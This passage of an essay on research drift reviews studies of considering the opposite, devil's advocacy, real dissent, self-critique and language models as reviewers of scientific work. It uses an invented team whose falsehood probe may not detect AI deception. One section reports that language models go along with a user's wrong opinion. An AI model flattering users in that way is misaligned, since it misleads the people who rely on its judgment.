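Other experiments support the explanation based on difficulty. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, people listed 4 or 12 ways a college football game or the 2000 US presidential election could have turned out differently. Listing 12 increased hindsight bias, except among people who attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge. In *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias*, people who contracted their brow muscles while considering other outcomes also rated the known outcome as more likely, which suggests that a feeling of effort can be enough to increase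 the bias. Sanna and Schwarz worked on all three papers, so a replication by an unconnected group would be useful.

Koriat and colleagues' volunteers improved after listing every reason they could find. This doesn't contradict the backfire, because they had no target number and gave only about three reasons per question, counting both sides. The backfire seems to happen when people have to keep listing reasons after they run out of ideas.

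A reasonable rule is to ask each person for only their one or two strongest contrary reasons. A team that wants a longer list can combine these. A quota of ten would be a poor way to look for drift even without the backfire, because one good reason is enough to show that a result does not answer the target problem. If the invented team struggled to find ten, it might take this as a sign that its probe was relevant after all.

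### Does training last?

A prompt works only if somebody remembers to use it, so researchers have tried to train people to consider contrary evidence by habit. Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, found 54 randomised trials of training for students, with 10,941 participants. Combining 160 effects from 41 studies, they estimated that training had an average benefit of g = 0.26, or about a quarter of a standard deviation (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39). If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained student would do better than about 60% of untrained students.

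That average covers many kinds of training, not just considering the opposite, and every study had an unclear or high risk of bias. It also leaves largely unresolved whether the benefit carries over from the classroom to real decisions. The representativeness heuristic, which was among the biases that seemed difficult to overcome, is behind the Tom W. experiment, in which people judged resemblance when asked about probability. This is especially discouraging for research drift because, of the biases in the review, representativeness may be the closest to problem substitution.

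*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) tested directly whether training carries over to decisions made outside it. Graduate business students in Paris played a detective video game for 80 to 100 minutes that gave them practice in noticing three biases, including confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. They also worked on a case in an ordinary class, either before or after the training depending on which session they had signed up for, without knowing that the case was connected to the game.

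The case was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Each student had to decide whether a racing team should compete on a cold day. One graph showed the temperatures at which the engine had failed, and another showed the temperatures of races without a failure. The first graph alone looked inconclusive, but the two together showed that the engine was almost certain to fail. Of the trained students, 58.8% chose to race, compared with 72.2% of the untrained. Sellier and colleagues describe the trained students as 29% less likely to make the wrong choice, but the difference between these shares is 13 percentage points, a relative fall of about 19%.

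The students were not randomly assigned, so those who trained early may have differed from the rest. But the effect persisted when Sellier and colleagues adjusted for grades and reasoning scores, and when they compared only students who had trained within a few days of the case. It is less certain how long the effect lasts. Among students who had trained 43 to 52 days earlier, 63.2% chose to race, which was not significantly worse than the 56.8% among those who had trained more recently. However, a simple comparison with the untrained students gives a p-value of about 0.23, so it is not clear that the older training still had any effect.

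In their written explanations, trained students gave fewer arguments for racing (1.45 versus 2.07 on average) but hardly any more against it (1.23 versus 1.08, not a significant difference). Training may therefore have made people less attached to the tempting answer without making them better at finding objections. That was enough in the racing case, where the missing evidence was on another graph in the same handout. The invented team never collected any examples of deception, so it has no such graph, and someone would have to notice that the examples were missing.

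Even experienced analysts need help avoiding confirmation bias. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested 116 master's students and 56 analysts who contribute to a European country's official assessment of risks such as floods and pandemics. Both groups took tests before and after about 40 minutes of training, which combined a short lecture with the same racing case. The analysts showed less confirmation bias than the students, even on questions outside their field, and both groups improved after training. But everyone received the training, so practice on the first test could explain some of the improvement. The second test followed immediately and used reasoning puzzles, so the results don't show whether the analysts' risk assessments improved.

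### The opposite of which claim?

In most of these experiments, the task made the opposite obvious. For example, the Sabines belonged to either India or Rome, and either the British or the Gurkhas won. A research team, however, has to choose which of its claims to reverse, and that choice affects whether it can discover drift.

The invented team would most naturally reverse the claim that its result is correct:

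> "Suppose that the 96% is wrong. What is the most likely reason?"

Like a standard premortem, this accuracy prompt could reveal leaked test data or wrong labels. It could also reveal that the team tried many probes and reported the one that scored best by chance. These faults are worth finding, but correcting them would not show whether the probe detects deception.

To find drift, the team has to reverse the claim that its result bears on the target problem:

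> "Suppose that the 96% is right, but tells us nothing about whether the probe detects deception. What is the most likely reason?"

This relevance prompt could produce the same answers as the "succeeded but irrelevant" premortem, but one person can apply it to a single result. It would not uncover leaked test data, because people using it assume that the figure is right. The team therefore needs both prompts, and should answer them separately so that an easy technical worry does not replace a harder one about relevance.

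The other form of considering the opposite is to ask how one would have judged contrary evidence, which is a useful check. Suppose the probe had scored 55% instead of 96%. If the team would have said that simple statements are a poor test of deception, rather than concluding that the probe could not detect deception, it should say the same about the 96%.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the team initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the probe can detect deception. It thinks a probe that can detect deception would have an 80% chance of scoring 96% on the statements, and one that cannot would have a 70% chance, since recognising falsehood is enough to get that score. After seeing the result, the team should raise its estimate only to (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.7), or about 33%. Now suppose the team instead tests the probe on a few deceptive and honest conversations,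 where a probe that can detect deception has an 80% chance of doing well and one that cannot has a 10% chance. If the probe did well, the estimate would rise from 30% to about 77%. The accuracy prompt can make the team more confident that the 96% is real, but the figure would still be just as weak as evidence that the probe detects deception.

The experiments support the accuracy prompt better than the relevance prompt. Koriat and colleagues had volunteers doubt their answers, but not consider whether they were answering the right question. The case for the relevance prompt extrapolates from the explanation for those results. If people seldom look for contrary reasons until asked, a team is unlikely to doubt the relevance of its work unless the prompt mentions it.

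As with the premortem variant, the team still has to check its answer, because explaining why the 96% is irrelevant will probably make it seem more likely to be irrelevant, whether or not it is. Explaining a patient's imagined future likewise made that future seem more likely.

Someone other than the author should also read the answer. In Koriat and colleagues' experiment, 11 of the 66 people asked for a contrary reason wrote only or mostly supporting ones. The risk analysts thought they were less biased than the average person, but how biased they thought they were was unrelated to how much confirmation bias they showed. A member of the invented team could sincerely answer the relevance prompt by writing that the probe has been tested on only twelve topics, and believe they had dealt with the question. A colleague could point out that this is a reason to test more topics and has nothing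 to do with deception.

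## Does an appointed devil's advocate work as well as a real dissenter?

A colleague can point this out only if they see the problem, and in a team whose members all agree, perhaps nobody will. One solution is to appoint a devil's advocate. In *How to Make the Best Decisions*, published in Spirituality & Health, the social psychologist Charlan Nemeth traces the role to a practice the Catholic Church introduced in 1587. The advocate argued against each candidate for sainthood, for example by claiming that their miracles were fraudulent.

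*Dialectical Approach* describes a management version of devil's advocacy in which one person proposes a plan and an appointed critic studies it for "inconsistencies, inaccuracies and irrelevancies". The decision makers then accept, modify or redevelop the plan. A related technique, dialectical inquiry, also requires the critics to propose a rival plan. Most experiments have compared one or both of these techniques with a procedure in which nobody is assigned to disagree.

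### Compared with no appointed opposition

Early experiments used a weak baseline, the expert approach, in which decision makers rely on analyses and proposals from staff experts. In *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, for example, people read about a company and suggested strategies for it. They received the expert approach, devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry, in writing or on video, and there was also a control group.

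De Dreu and Weingart (2003) report that Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of research on devil's advocacy found that individuals who had heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than those who had not. In *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk report that past research had found both techniques better than expert-based approaches without conflict. An advocate therefore seems to help people who would otherwise hear only one side.

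Groups that discuss a problem until they agree are a harder comparison, because their members are free to object. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, studied middle managers involved in strategic planning. Groups using dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy made significantly better decisions than consensus groups, with no difference between the two techniques. Managers in the dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy groups also reported re-examining their own assumptions more, but they were less willing to accept the group's decision. With practice, all three kinds of group made better decisions in less time.

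To explain such results, *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) compared the quality of each group's recommendations and assumptions with the average for its members. Groups that used devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry did significantly better than that average, and consensus groups did not. However, a group can beat its average member and still do worse than its best one. Nobody carried out the strategies, so the study assessed the quality of the recommendations and assumptions without testing how they would work in practice.

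The scores for assumptions are the most relevant to research drift, because a team that has swapped its question usually relies on an unstated assumption. The invented team assumes a probe that detects falsehood will also detect deception. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task without a clear structure. Groups using devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than groups using dialectical inquiry, but took longer to produce their plans.

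Some comparisons find no advantage for structured conflict. Robertson (2002), in *A Comparison of Three Group Decision-Making Strategies*, assigned 72 undergraduates to 12 groups and found no significant difference between devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry and unstructured discussion in decision quality or commitment to the decision. With only about four groups per technique, the study could have missed a small or moderate effect. In *Virtual Group Strategic Decision Making Using Structured Conflict and Consensus Approaches* (2005), online groups made equally effective decisions with dialectical inquiry and with a constructive form of consensus, but the dialectical inquiry groups thought they had evaluated the options more deeply. A team's belief that it discussed its options thoroughly is therefore weak evidence that it did.

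Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies from the fifty years after the first work on dialectical inquiry. He concludes that experiments favour devil's advocacy, while case and field studies support dialectical inquiry. Most participants in the experiments were students, whereas the field studies involved practising managers and their leaders. Fjermestad thinks research has neglected leadership. Leadership could matter a great deal in a research team, where the person who appoints the advocate may also run the project the advocate criticises.

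### The same arguments from a sincere dissenter

Nemeth doubted that a group could get the benefits of dissent by having someone act it out. In an experiment that her team began in 1998, participants sat in groups of four at a partitioned table and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They chose the victim's compensation for pain and suffering from eight bands, ranging from "$1 to $75,000" to "over $525,000". Everyone initially chose less than $150,000, as the team had expected from an earlier test.

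The experimenters had written all the other members' messages in advance. Two members always agreed with the participant. The third also agreed in some groups but argued for high compensation in others. In those groups, participants learned either that this was the third member's real opinion or that the experimenter had asked that member to play devil's advocate. The arguments were identical, so any difference between these two conditions had to come from how participants saw the person making them.

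Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. The experimenters counted how many were original, rather than paraphrases of the case or of other people's comments, and recorded whether the thoughts favoured the participant's own position or considered both sides. People who had faced an authentic dissenter listed the largest number of original thoughts and gave balanced attention to the two sides. People who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting their existing position than they did, which psychologists call bolstering.

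Nemeth concludes that a devil's advocate has the opposite of the intended effect. Her account supports a narrower conclusion, because it compares bolstering in the devil's-advocate groups with bolstering in the authentic-dissent groups, but not in the groups where everyone agreed. An advocate produced less balanced thinking than a dissenter, but the group might have done no better without an advocate.

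Perhaps participants discounted the advocate because they did not know what she really thought. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested this with three versions of the role. In the first, nobody knew the advocate's own opinion. In the second, everyone knew she disagreed with what she was arguing, and in the third, everyone knew she believed it. Other groups had an authentic dissenter, who held the same view but had not been asked to play a role. An accomplice typed the same scripted comments in every condition while the group discussed a management problem for eight rounds. Participants then suggested as many solutions as they could.

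People who had faced the authentic dissenter produced more solutions, and more creative ones, than people who had faced any of the advocates, even the advocate who openly held the same belief as the dissenter and used the same words. The three versions of the advocate did not differ significantly in their effect. Nemeth's account of the two experiments gives neither the sample sizes nor the size of the differences. If there were few participants, the experiment could have missed modest differences between the three versions.

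### Why being appointed might matter

One possible explanation is that sincere disagreement is itself evidence. Suppose the invented team thinks there is a 20% chance that its probe is irrelevant to deception. A thoughtful colleague has a 60% chance of objecting if the probe is irrelevant and a 20% chance if it is relevant. If she objects, the team should raise its estimate to (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2), or about 43%. An appointed advocate would object either way, so her objection alone should leave the estimate at 20%. The numbers are made up to illustrate why it can be reasonable to give less weight to an appointed critic.

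This cannot explain the whole result, however. When everyone knew that the advocate believed her case, they had as much evidence of her opinion as of the dissenter's, yet she still had less effect. Nemeth suggests people think and interact differently with someone who is playing a part, because they can't persuade that person to change position. She also thinks a role-player doesn't show the courage of someone who disagrees by choice. The experiment did not test these explanations separately.

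The scripts made the comparison fair, but they also meant that the advocate did not have to think of her own arguments. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research in which people struggled to argue for points they did not believe and produced superficial objections, which is one reason some researchers are trying language models as devil's advocates. An appointed advocate could therefore do worse in an ordinary meeting, where she has no script, than in Nemeth's experiments.

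However, an advocate can help by making a good point as well as by getting others to think more widely, and Nemeth's experiments leave out the first. She measured what participants thought of after hearing a fixed set of arguments, not whether the arguments themselves were useful. The invented team might only need to hear that a model can deceive someone with true statements, which is true whether the speaker believes it or was told to say it. The danger is that the team will treat the point as part of a performance and never check it.

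### Groups that really disagree

A separate group of researchers studied live discussions. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, recruited 201 employees and managers and asked for their individual preferences before forming groups of three. In some groups, all three people preferred the same option, while in others, one disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind used devil's advocacy and some did not, which produced four combinations:

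| | No devil's advocacy | Devil's advocacy |
|---|---|---|
| **All prefer the same option** | No planned challenge | Contrived dissent only |
| **One disagrees with two** | Genuine dissent only | Both kinds of dissent |

Schulz-Hardt and his colleagues measured whether groups looked mainly for information that supported their favoured option. Genuine disagreement prevented this bias more effectively than devil's advocacy. The participants were working adults who could answer one another, so the advantage of real dissent does not depend on Nemeth's scripts or measures. However, the study had only 67 groups across the four combinations, and a less biased search does not guarantee a better decision.

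Confidence partly explained the effect, probably because groups that disagreed were less sure of their choice and so more willing to look at evidence against it. So lower confidence is more useful than it seemed in the premortem experiments, if it leads people to look for different evidence.

Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, used a similar design to study why groups persist with losing choices. Groups of three repeatedly decided how to divide money between two alternatives. Groups persisted less when their members had begun with different preferences and they also used a devil's advocate. The formal role may have helped a real minority get a hearing, although the result does not establish this. The result does suggest that a team should not treat an advocate and a dissenter as substitutes.

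The resemblance to drift is imperfect, because a group that keeps putting money into a losing alternative can at least see its losses.

### How the two sets of results fit together

The favourable experiments and Nemeth's are compatible because they used different comparisons. Schwenk's review and the work of Schweiger and his colleagues suggest that an advocate is often better than no organised challenge, while Nemeth and Schulz-Hardt found that an advocate does less than someone who really disagrees. The studies also used different measures, so their results don't form a single ranking. A group with an advocate could write a better strategy than a consensus group even if its members spent more time defending their first opinions than they would have with a real dissenter.

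Later research on real disagreement mostly supports its value. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues had 135 groups of three choose among four job candidates. Each member had only some of the information, so the group could identify the best candidate only by combining what its members knew. Groups that disagreed at the start did better than groups that agreed on a worse candidate, which seldom found the best one.

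Klocke (2007) also found that initial disagreement improved decisions, but only in groups that had not received training designed to reduce bias. People in divided groups were more inclined to share information that supported their own preference, but they evaluated what they heard with less bias. The training led groups to discuss more information but did not improve their decisions, so counting the new points raised in a meeting may be a poor way to judge an advocate.

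None of these later experiments repeated Nemeth's comparison between a dissenter and a devil's advocate who believes the case she argues, so that result still rests largely on one experiment. The broader finding that real dissent works better than appointed dissent has better support, because two research groups reached it using different tasks. Schulz-Hardt, Mojzisch and Vogelgesang (2009) conclude in their review chapter, *Dissent as a facilitator*, that researchers still need to learn how organisations can make the best use of dissent.

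### Arguing within the wrong question

In all of these experiments, the advocate or dissenter disagreed about the answer, wanting higher compensation, a different candidate or another division of the money. Everyone accepted the question the experimenter had set, so none of the experiments shows that an appointed advocate, or even a sincere dissenter, will notice that a group has changed its question.

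An advocate from within the team is especially likely to miss this. Suppose the invented team asks one of its engineers to argue against the probe. She knows the code and the data, so she says that 96% may be too high, that the statements are too short, and that a larger model might give different results. The team promises to run three more tests. Her objections are conscientious, but they all concern whether the probe can detect falsehood. Her criticism could even do harm, because the team can now say that the deception project has survived a devil's advocate.

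Sincere dissent can have the same limitation. Two members of the team might sincerely disagree for months about which layer of the model to probe, and by the standards of the experiments this might improve their thinking about layers. But their argument would reveal drift only if somebody disagreed about what the result shows.

Dialectical inquiry, which its supporters designed to expose hidden assumptions and give managers a broader view of the planning problem, would help here only if the critics' rival plan challenged the right assumption. If they had to build a plan on the assumption that detecting falsehood is not enough, they would probably propose collecting examples of deception. But if they took the opposite of "use a linear probe" to be "use a larger classifier", their plan would have the same fault as the original.

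An outsider may challenge that assumption more readily, but can also judge the project by their own standard. The Church abolished the office of devil's advocate in 1983, and later invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, a fierce critic of Mother Teresa, to argue against making her a saint. One of his complaints was that she wanted to convert people to Catholicism, which the Church decided was irrelevant. Similarly, an outsider might tell the invented team to study bias instead of deception. That may be good advice about priorities, but it doesn't show that the team has drifted from the question it chose.

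### What to ask the advocate to attack

What follows is inference, since none of these experiments tested a brief written to find drift. If an advocate tends to accept the question, the brief should build on the relevance prompt and tell them to attack the link between the project's results and its target problem. As in the premortem variant, the leader should start from the question as the team first wrote it, and could then say:

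> "Accept every number in the report. Argue that we still don't know whether the probe detects deception. Describe a conversation in which the probe works exactly as reported but still misleads us. Then say what test would prove you wrong."

The invented team's advocate might describe a model that sells an insurance policy using only true statements but omitting the exclusion that matters to the customer. A probe for false statements would not flag this. To answer her, the team would have to test the probe on such conversations. Some alignment groups give a related task to an appointed breaker, who looks for cases where a proposed solution fails.

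The advocate should also have enough time to build a serious case. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth told Schlitz about Finchwood Capital, an investment firm that requires a contrary memo after it decides to buy a stock. The firm spends several days writing pages on why the decision is wrong, and the case has to stand up to questioning. Nemeth thinks this is about as close as a group can get to authentic dissent without a dissenter, but she gives no evidence that the memos improve the firm's results. As with contrary reasons, one or two strong objections are probably better than a long list.

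Even an excellent memo may change nothing. Nemeth also told Schlitz that the majority position on a jury's first ballot predicts the final verdict almost 90% of the time, which suggests that a minority seldom prevails. The lower acceptance in Schweiger's groups is also a concern, because people who dislike a decision may not carry it out well. Before the advocate speaks, the leader could agree to reply in writing with a test the team will run, a change to the report's claim, or a reason why the objection fails. This would address the second and third parts of the three-part test, which the advocate cannot satisfy alone.

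A team should also look for real disagreement before it appoints a devil's advocate. Schulz-Hardt and his colleagues asked people for their preferences individually before any discussion, and a leader can do something similar. Each member of the invented team could privately write down how likely the probe is to catch a model that is misleading a customer, and why. If four people write 90% and one writes 30%, the team has found a real dissenter on the target problem. Nemeth's result suggests that the leader should ask her to explain her own view rather than make her the official devil's advocate, because the title could lead her colleagues to take her less seriously.

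## How well can researchers find faults in their own work?

If everyone in a team sincerely agrees, the members have to look for faults in work they believe in. This self-red-teaming depends on their ability to judge their own arguments as strictly as other people's.

Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, tested this by getting people to criticise their own arguments without realising it. In the first of two experiments, 237 online participants solved five short logic problems, choosing one of five answers to each and explaining their choice. They then saw each problem again with a reminder of their own answer, plus an answer and explanation supposedly from another participant, and could change their minds.

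For one problem, the experimenters had presented each person's own answer and explanation as the other participant's. The reminder of the person's earlier answer showed one they had never given. If they had been wrong, it showed the right answer, and if they had been right, it showed the most common wrong one.

About half of the participants later said they had noticed the switch, and the main analysis left them out. The rest rejected their own arguments more than half the time, and rejected bad arguments more often than good ones:

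| | Own argument for a wrong answer | Own argument for a right answer | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | 66% rejected | 41% rejected | 56% rejected |
| **Second experiment** | 69% rejected | 43% rejected | 58% rejected |

The second experiment, with 174 people, added an earlier stage in which participants answered quickly, then wrote a justification and could revise their answer. They changed 17% of their wrong answers and 13% of their right ones, not a significant difference. Justifying an answer therefore did little to help people tell whether it was right, but they could partly tell a few minutes later, when they thought the justification was someone else's.

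Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* points out that the people who noticed the switch tended to have done well on the problems. Some of those who missed it may not have been paying much attention to the problems or to their own answers.

The switch also changed two things at once, because people believed that someone else had written the argument and that they held a different view. In *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, people estimating life expectancy gave more weight to a figure falsely presented as their own than to their own earlier estimate presented as advice. People may therefore have rejected some of the arguments out of loyalty to whichever answer they thought was theirs. Loyalty alone would not explain why they rejected more bad arguments than good ones, but its possible influence suggests that hiding the author's name may not be enough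 if the reader still agrees with the conclusion.

Another difficulty for the invented team is that even a stricter reader might approve of its argument that the probe can separate true statements from false ones, because that argument is sound.

### What authors know about their own papers

Researchers are poor at predicting how others will judge their work. In *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) surveyed authors who had submitted papers to NeurIPS 2021, a machine-learning conference. They told respondents that the conference had accepted about 21% of papers over the previous four years, yet the median prediction was a 70% chance of acceptance. The conference accepted 25.8% of papers. Predictions of up to 35% were fairly accurate, but above that level, more confident authors were no more likely to have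 their papers accepted.

Rastogi and colleagues scored each prediction by squaring the gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better. Someone who gave every paper a 50% chance would score 0.25. Even authors whom the conference had invited to oversee other reviewers averaged 0.33.

This doesn't prove that the authors were unaware of their papers' weaknesses, since they may have hoped that reviewers would miss them. Acceptance also depends partly on luck. Two independent committees that assessed the same papers disagreed on 23% of them. Authors also submitted only about 27% of the possible predictions, and those who responded may have been unusually hopeful.

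Authors did better at comparing their papers with one another. When the conference accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author's ranking matched the decision 66% of the time. In *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected rankings from 1,342 authors at another large conference and used them to adjust the reviewers' scores. For instance, if the paper an author ranked first had scored 5 and the one ranked second had scored 6, the method would move both to 5.5. The adjusted scores were better estimates of the score a paper could expect from reviewers in general. Authors therefore have some private knowledge of their papers' relative quality, although a comparison with reviewers' scores cannot reveal a fault that authors and reviewers both overlook.

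When co-authors ranked the papers they had written together, they disagreed 32% of the time, so members of a team may disagree more than their joint report suggests. A leader polling members privately could therefore also ask which of the project's results bears most on the target problem. Nobody has tested whether such rankings reveal drift.

Criticism can also raise authors' opinion of their work. Over 30% of respondents asked about a paper that was eventually rejected said their opinion of it had improved after they saw the reviews. The response rate was only 12.3%, and some respondents may have learned that their work was better than they had feared. But the rise resembles the rebound in confidence after a premortem, and is a reason not to treat surviving a review as evidence of relevance.

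### Doubts that stay private

Some faults are visible only to the people who did the work. In *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*, Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues (2021) invited psychologists to explain publicly why they had lost confidence in the main result of one of their own papers. They accepted only cases where the researcher took responsibility for a theoretical or methodological mistake, and received 13 statements. Simine Vazire, for example, wrote that she had run many more analyses than she reported and chosen the ones that made the most striking contrast, which a reader of the published paper could hardly have known.

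Rickard Carlsson's statement comes closest to describing research drift. He published two studies of a new way to measure stereotypes, and later realised that the second study's analysis tested a different hypothesis from the first study's. He had added that analysis after the second round of peer review, so outside criticism doesn't always keep a project on its original question. When he applied the first study's analysis to the second study's data, only one of the two original effects held up.

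Tom Heyman's question stayed the same, but his experiment could not answer it. He had used three kinds of word pairs to separate two mental processes, and later saw that the pairs also differed in other ways.

Rohrer and colleagues also surveyed 316 scientists anonymously to find out how common such doubts are. Of these, 44% had lost confidence in at least one of their findings, but only 17% of the cases they described were on the public record. Among those who had stayed silent, 68% did not feel sure enough to speak, 46% thought the finding had attracted too little attention to need a correction, and 33% worried about hurting their co-authors' feelings. The sample was not representative, and researchers interested in errors may have been more likely to reply. Still, the results suggest that researchers who notice a fault do not necessarily admit it. A team could address some of the reasons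 for silence by collecting doubts before publication, including those that people are only 30% sure of.

The statements also show how authors found their mistakes. Julia Strand found a timing error in her software when she tried to replicate and extend her own study. Ben Jones and Lisa DeBruine reconsidered a result after their analysis was questioned by a colleague who was preparing to use their open data in a workshop. In both cases, someone had a reason to use the work again, which is a more specific prompt than being told to be critical.

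### Paying outsiders to look

In 2020, a group of psychologists paid five critics to look for errors in a manuscript that Nicholas Coles and three co-authors had volunteered and were ready to submit (Lakens and Tiokhin, 2020, *The Red Team Challenge (Part 3)*). The manuscript was about whether smiling makes people happier by itself or because someone tells them that it will. The organisers chose four critics with different kinds of expertise and one as a wildcard, and gave them three weeks and full access to the materials, data and code. Each critic received $200, and the organisers promised a donation to charity for every important error found.

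The critics submitted 107 reports. A neutral arbiter concluded that these contained 18 distinct issues worth rewarding, of which five were major:

- two previously unknown limitations of a key experimental manipulation;
- a poorly designed and described calculation of how many participants the study needed;
- a statistical test reported incorrectly in the supplementary materials;
- missing information about the sample.

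The authors held back the manuscript and began a new study to address some of the problems. Cursor's *Successful test with 'red team' for criticism on research plan*, from the news site of Eindhoven University of Technology, reports six critical errors, whereas the organisers counted five. The payments support the organisers' count, because six critical errors at $100 each would have left only $60 of the $660 in donations for at least twelve smaller ones, which earned $10 or $20 each. Cursor also reports that the critics spent about twelve hours each, and that the people instructing participants knew the purpose of the study, which was one important flaw.

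This project satisfied all three parts of the test for a remedy. The limitations of the manipulation are the most relevant to drift because they affect whether the experiment tested what its authors intended. However, the organisers call the project a feasibility study and conclude only that such a project can be done. It involved one manuscript, and nobody paid the original authors to spend another sixty hours searching for faults, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from being an outsider and how much from time, pay and access to the data.

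A second example suggests that more checking by insiders is an imperfect substitute for outside checking. The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* reports that Russell Poldrack checked a tenth of the papers in Jan Wessel's literature review and found minor mistakes that did not affect the results. Wessel then had his trainees check all of the papers again. They found further mistakes but introduced some new ones, and a repeated check still misses any kind of fault that the first one wasn't designed to find.

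### Language models as critics

Most drafts don't justify five critics working for three weeks, but a language model can read one for a few cents. Researchers test these models by planting faults in scientific work and counting how many the models find. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers by changing or deleting passages. GPT-5.5 caught 71, the most of any single system, and a commercial reviewing tool caught the fewest, at 30. Together, the systems caught 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so the gain came from combining different systems.

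All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statements about preregistration and about reporting every measure, and no system flagged that the paper might have left out measures. This is discouraging for detecting drift, because the invented team's lack of deceptive conversations is also an omission.

The study did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, about seven for every planted error it caught. The comments that didn't match a planted error may have been mistaken, or may have identified faults that were already there. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), three open-weight models reported "clear errors" in most of the published articles they read, and one did so in over 90% of the articles from six of the eight journals. These figures don't give a false-alarm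 rate for the best current models, because nobody checked the individual claims and the three models are weaker.

An appointed devil's advocate objects whether or not a project has drifted, so the objection is little evidence of drift. The same is true of any objection that researchers would raise against their own work either way, which is why it matters how often they object to projects that haven't drifted.

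Judging a plan before anyone carries it out is closer to what a drifting team needs. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiment plans from published machine-learning papers and made a copy of each with one methodological flaw, usually by changing about 2% of the text. In one category of flaw, measurement mismatch, "the experiment measures the wrong thing even if the measurement is computed correctly", which closely matches the invented team's mistake.

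For each of 1,858 pairs, a model read the research context and both plans, and had to pick the sounder plan in both presentation orders. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 77.9% of pairs, compared with 25% expected from guessing. On a sample of 1,000 pairs, it also rated each plan without seeing the other, and scored the original higher 68.8% of the time, compared with 50% from guessing. This second test is more realistic, since a team rarely has a sound copy of its plan for comparison. Both figures combine all kinds of flaw. The pairs were harder than average because Ebadian and colleagues had removed those that several models solved easily, and they estimate that about 14% of the pairs were not valid tests. But a real project may have several interrelated weaknesses instead of one isolated flaw.

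When models chose the flawed plan, they had often noticed the problem but excused it as standard practice, or mistaken a more detailed description for a more rigorous one. The first error would be a problem for the invented team, because every step it took was standard practice.

On a harder subset, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better when they knew that one plan contained a flaw, and better still when they knew which type. It may therefore be more useful to ask a model whether the measurement matches the question than whether the plan is sound. But every pair contained a flaw, so the experiment could not measure how often the same instruction would lead a model to object wrongly to a good plan. The models could also read each experiment's purpose in the research context. If the invented team described its goal as detecting false statements, a model would have no mismatch to find.

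### When authors use models on their own drafts

Surveys suggest that researchers act on criticism from AI review tools. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) describes a trial at two conferences, STOC (theoretical computer science) and ICML (machine learning). One in ten of the STOC authors who responded said the tool had found significant errors in their theoretical results that took more than an hour to fix. At ICML, more than one in three said so, although *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) reports the figure as 35.4% of theory-paper authors only. Also at ICML, 31% ran entirely new experiments because of the feedback.

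Over 90% of respondents called the feedback mostly or very helpful, but only 56% at STOC and 65% at ICML considered it mostly or entirely grounded. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that respondents at AAAI preferred model-written reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. Satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a review would catch drift, because authors may be very happy with a review that doesn't point out that they are asking the wrong question.

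A model may also be too agreeable. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), language models went along with a user's wrong opinion significantly more often when the prompt began "I believe" than when it began "They believe". Whether the user claimed to be an expert made no difference. Those experiments used older models and didn't concern research plans, and neither Litvak nor Ebadian and colleagues varied whose work the model was told it was judging. We therefore don't know how much agreeableness weakens the criticism that current models give. Presenting a draft as a stranger's takes no extra effort, so it is a sensible precaution. It is also unknown whether models judge plans they wrote as reliably as other people's, which matters if the team used the same model to design the experiment.

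### Models as devil's advocates in groups

A model can also join a discussion, and it has no career or working relationships to protect. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 138 groups of three chose among job candidates by text chat. Each member had only part of the information, as in the hiring task that Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues used. In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the conversation and sent a message when it judged that one would help. It summarised the discussion, prompted a quiet member or argued for an alternative. GPT-5 was not told which candidate was best.

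All three members chose the right candidate in 56.5% of the groups with the model and 32.6% of those without it. The improvement was the same whether the model wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. However, the experiment tested the three kinds of message together, so devil's advocacy may have contributed little. Groups with the model were also much more likely to vote unanimously for a candidate, whether right or wrong. Since a group counted as correct only if it was unanimous, part of the gain may have come from persuading a lone dissenter.

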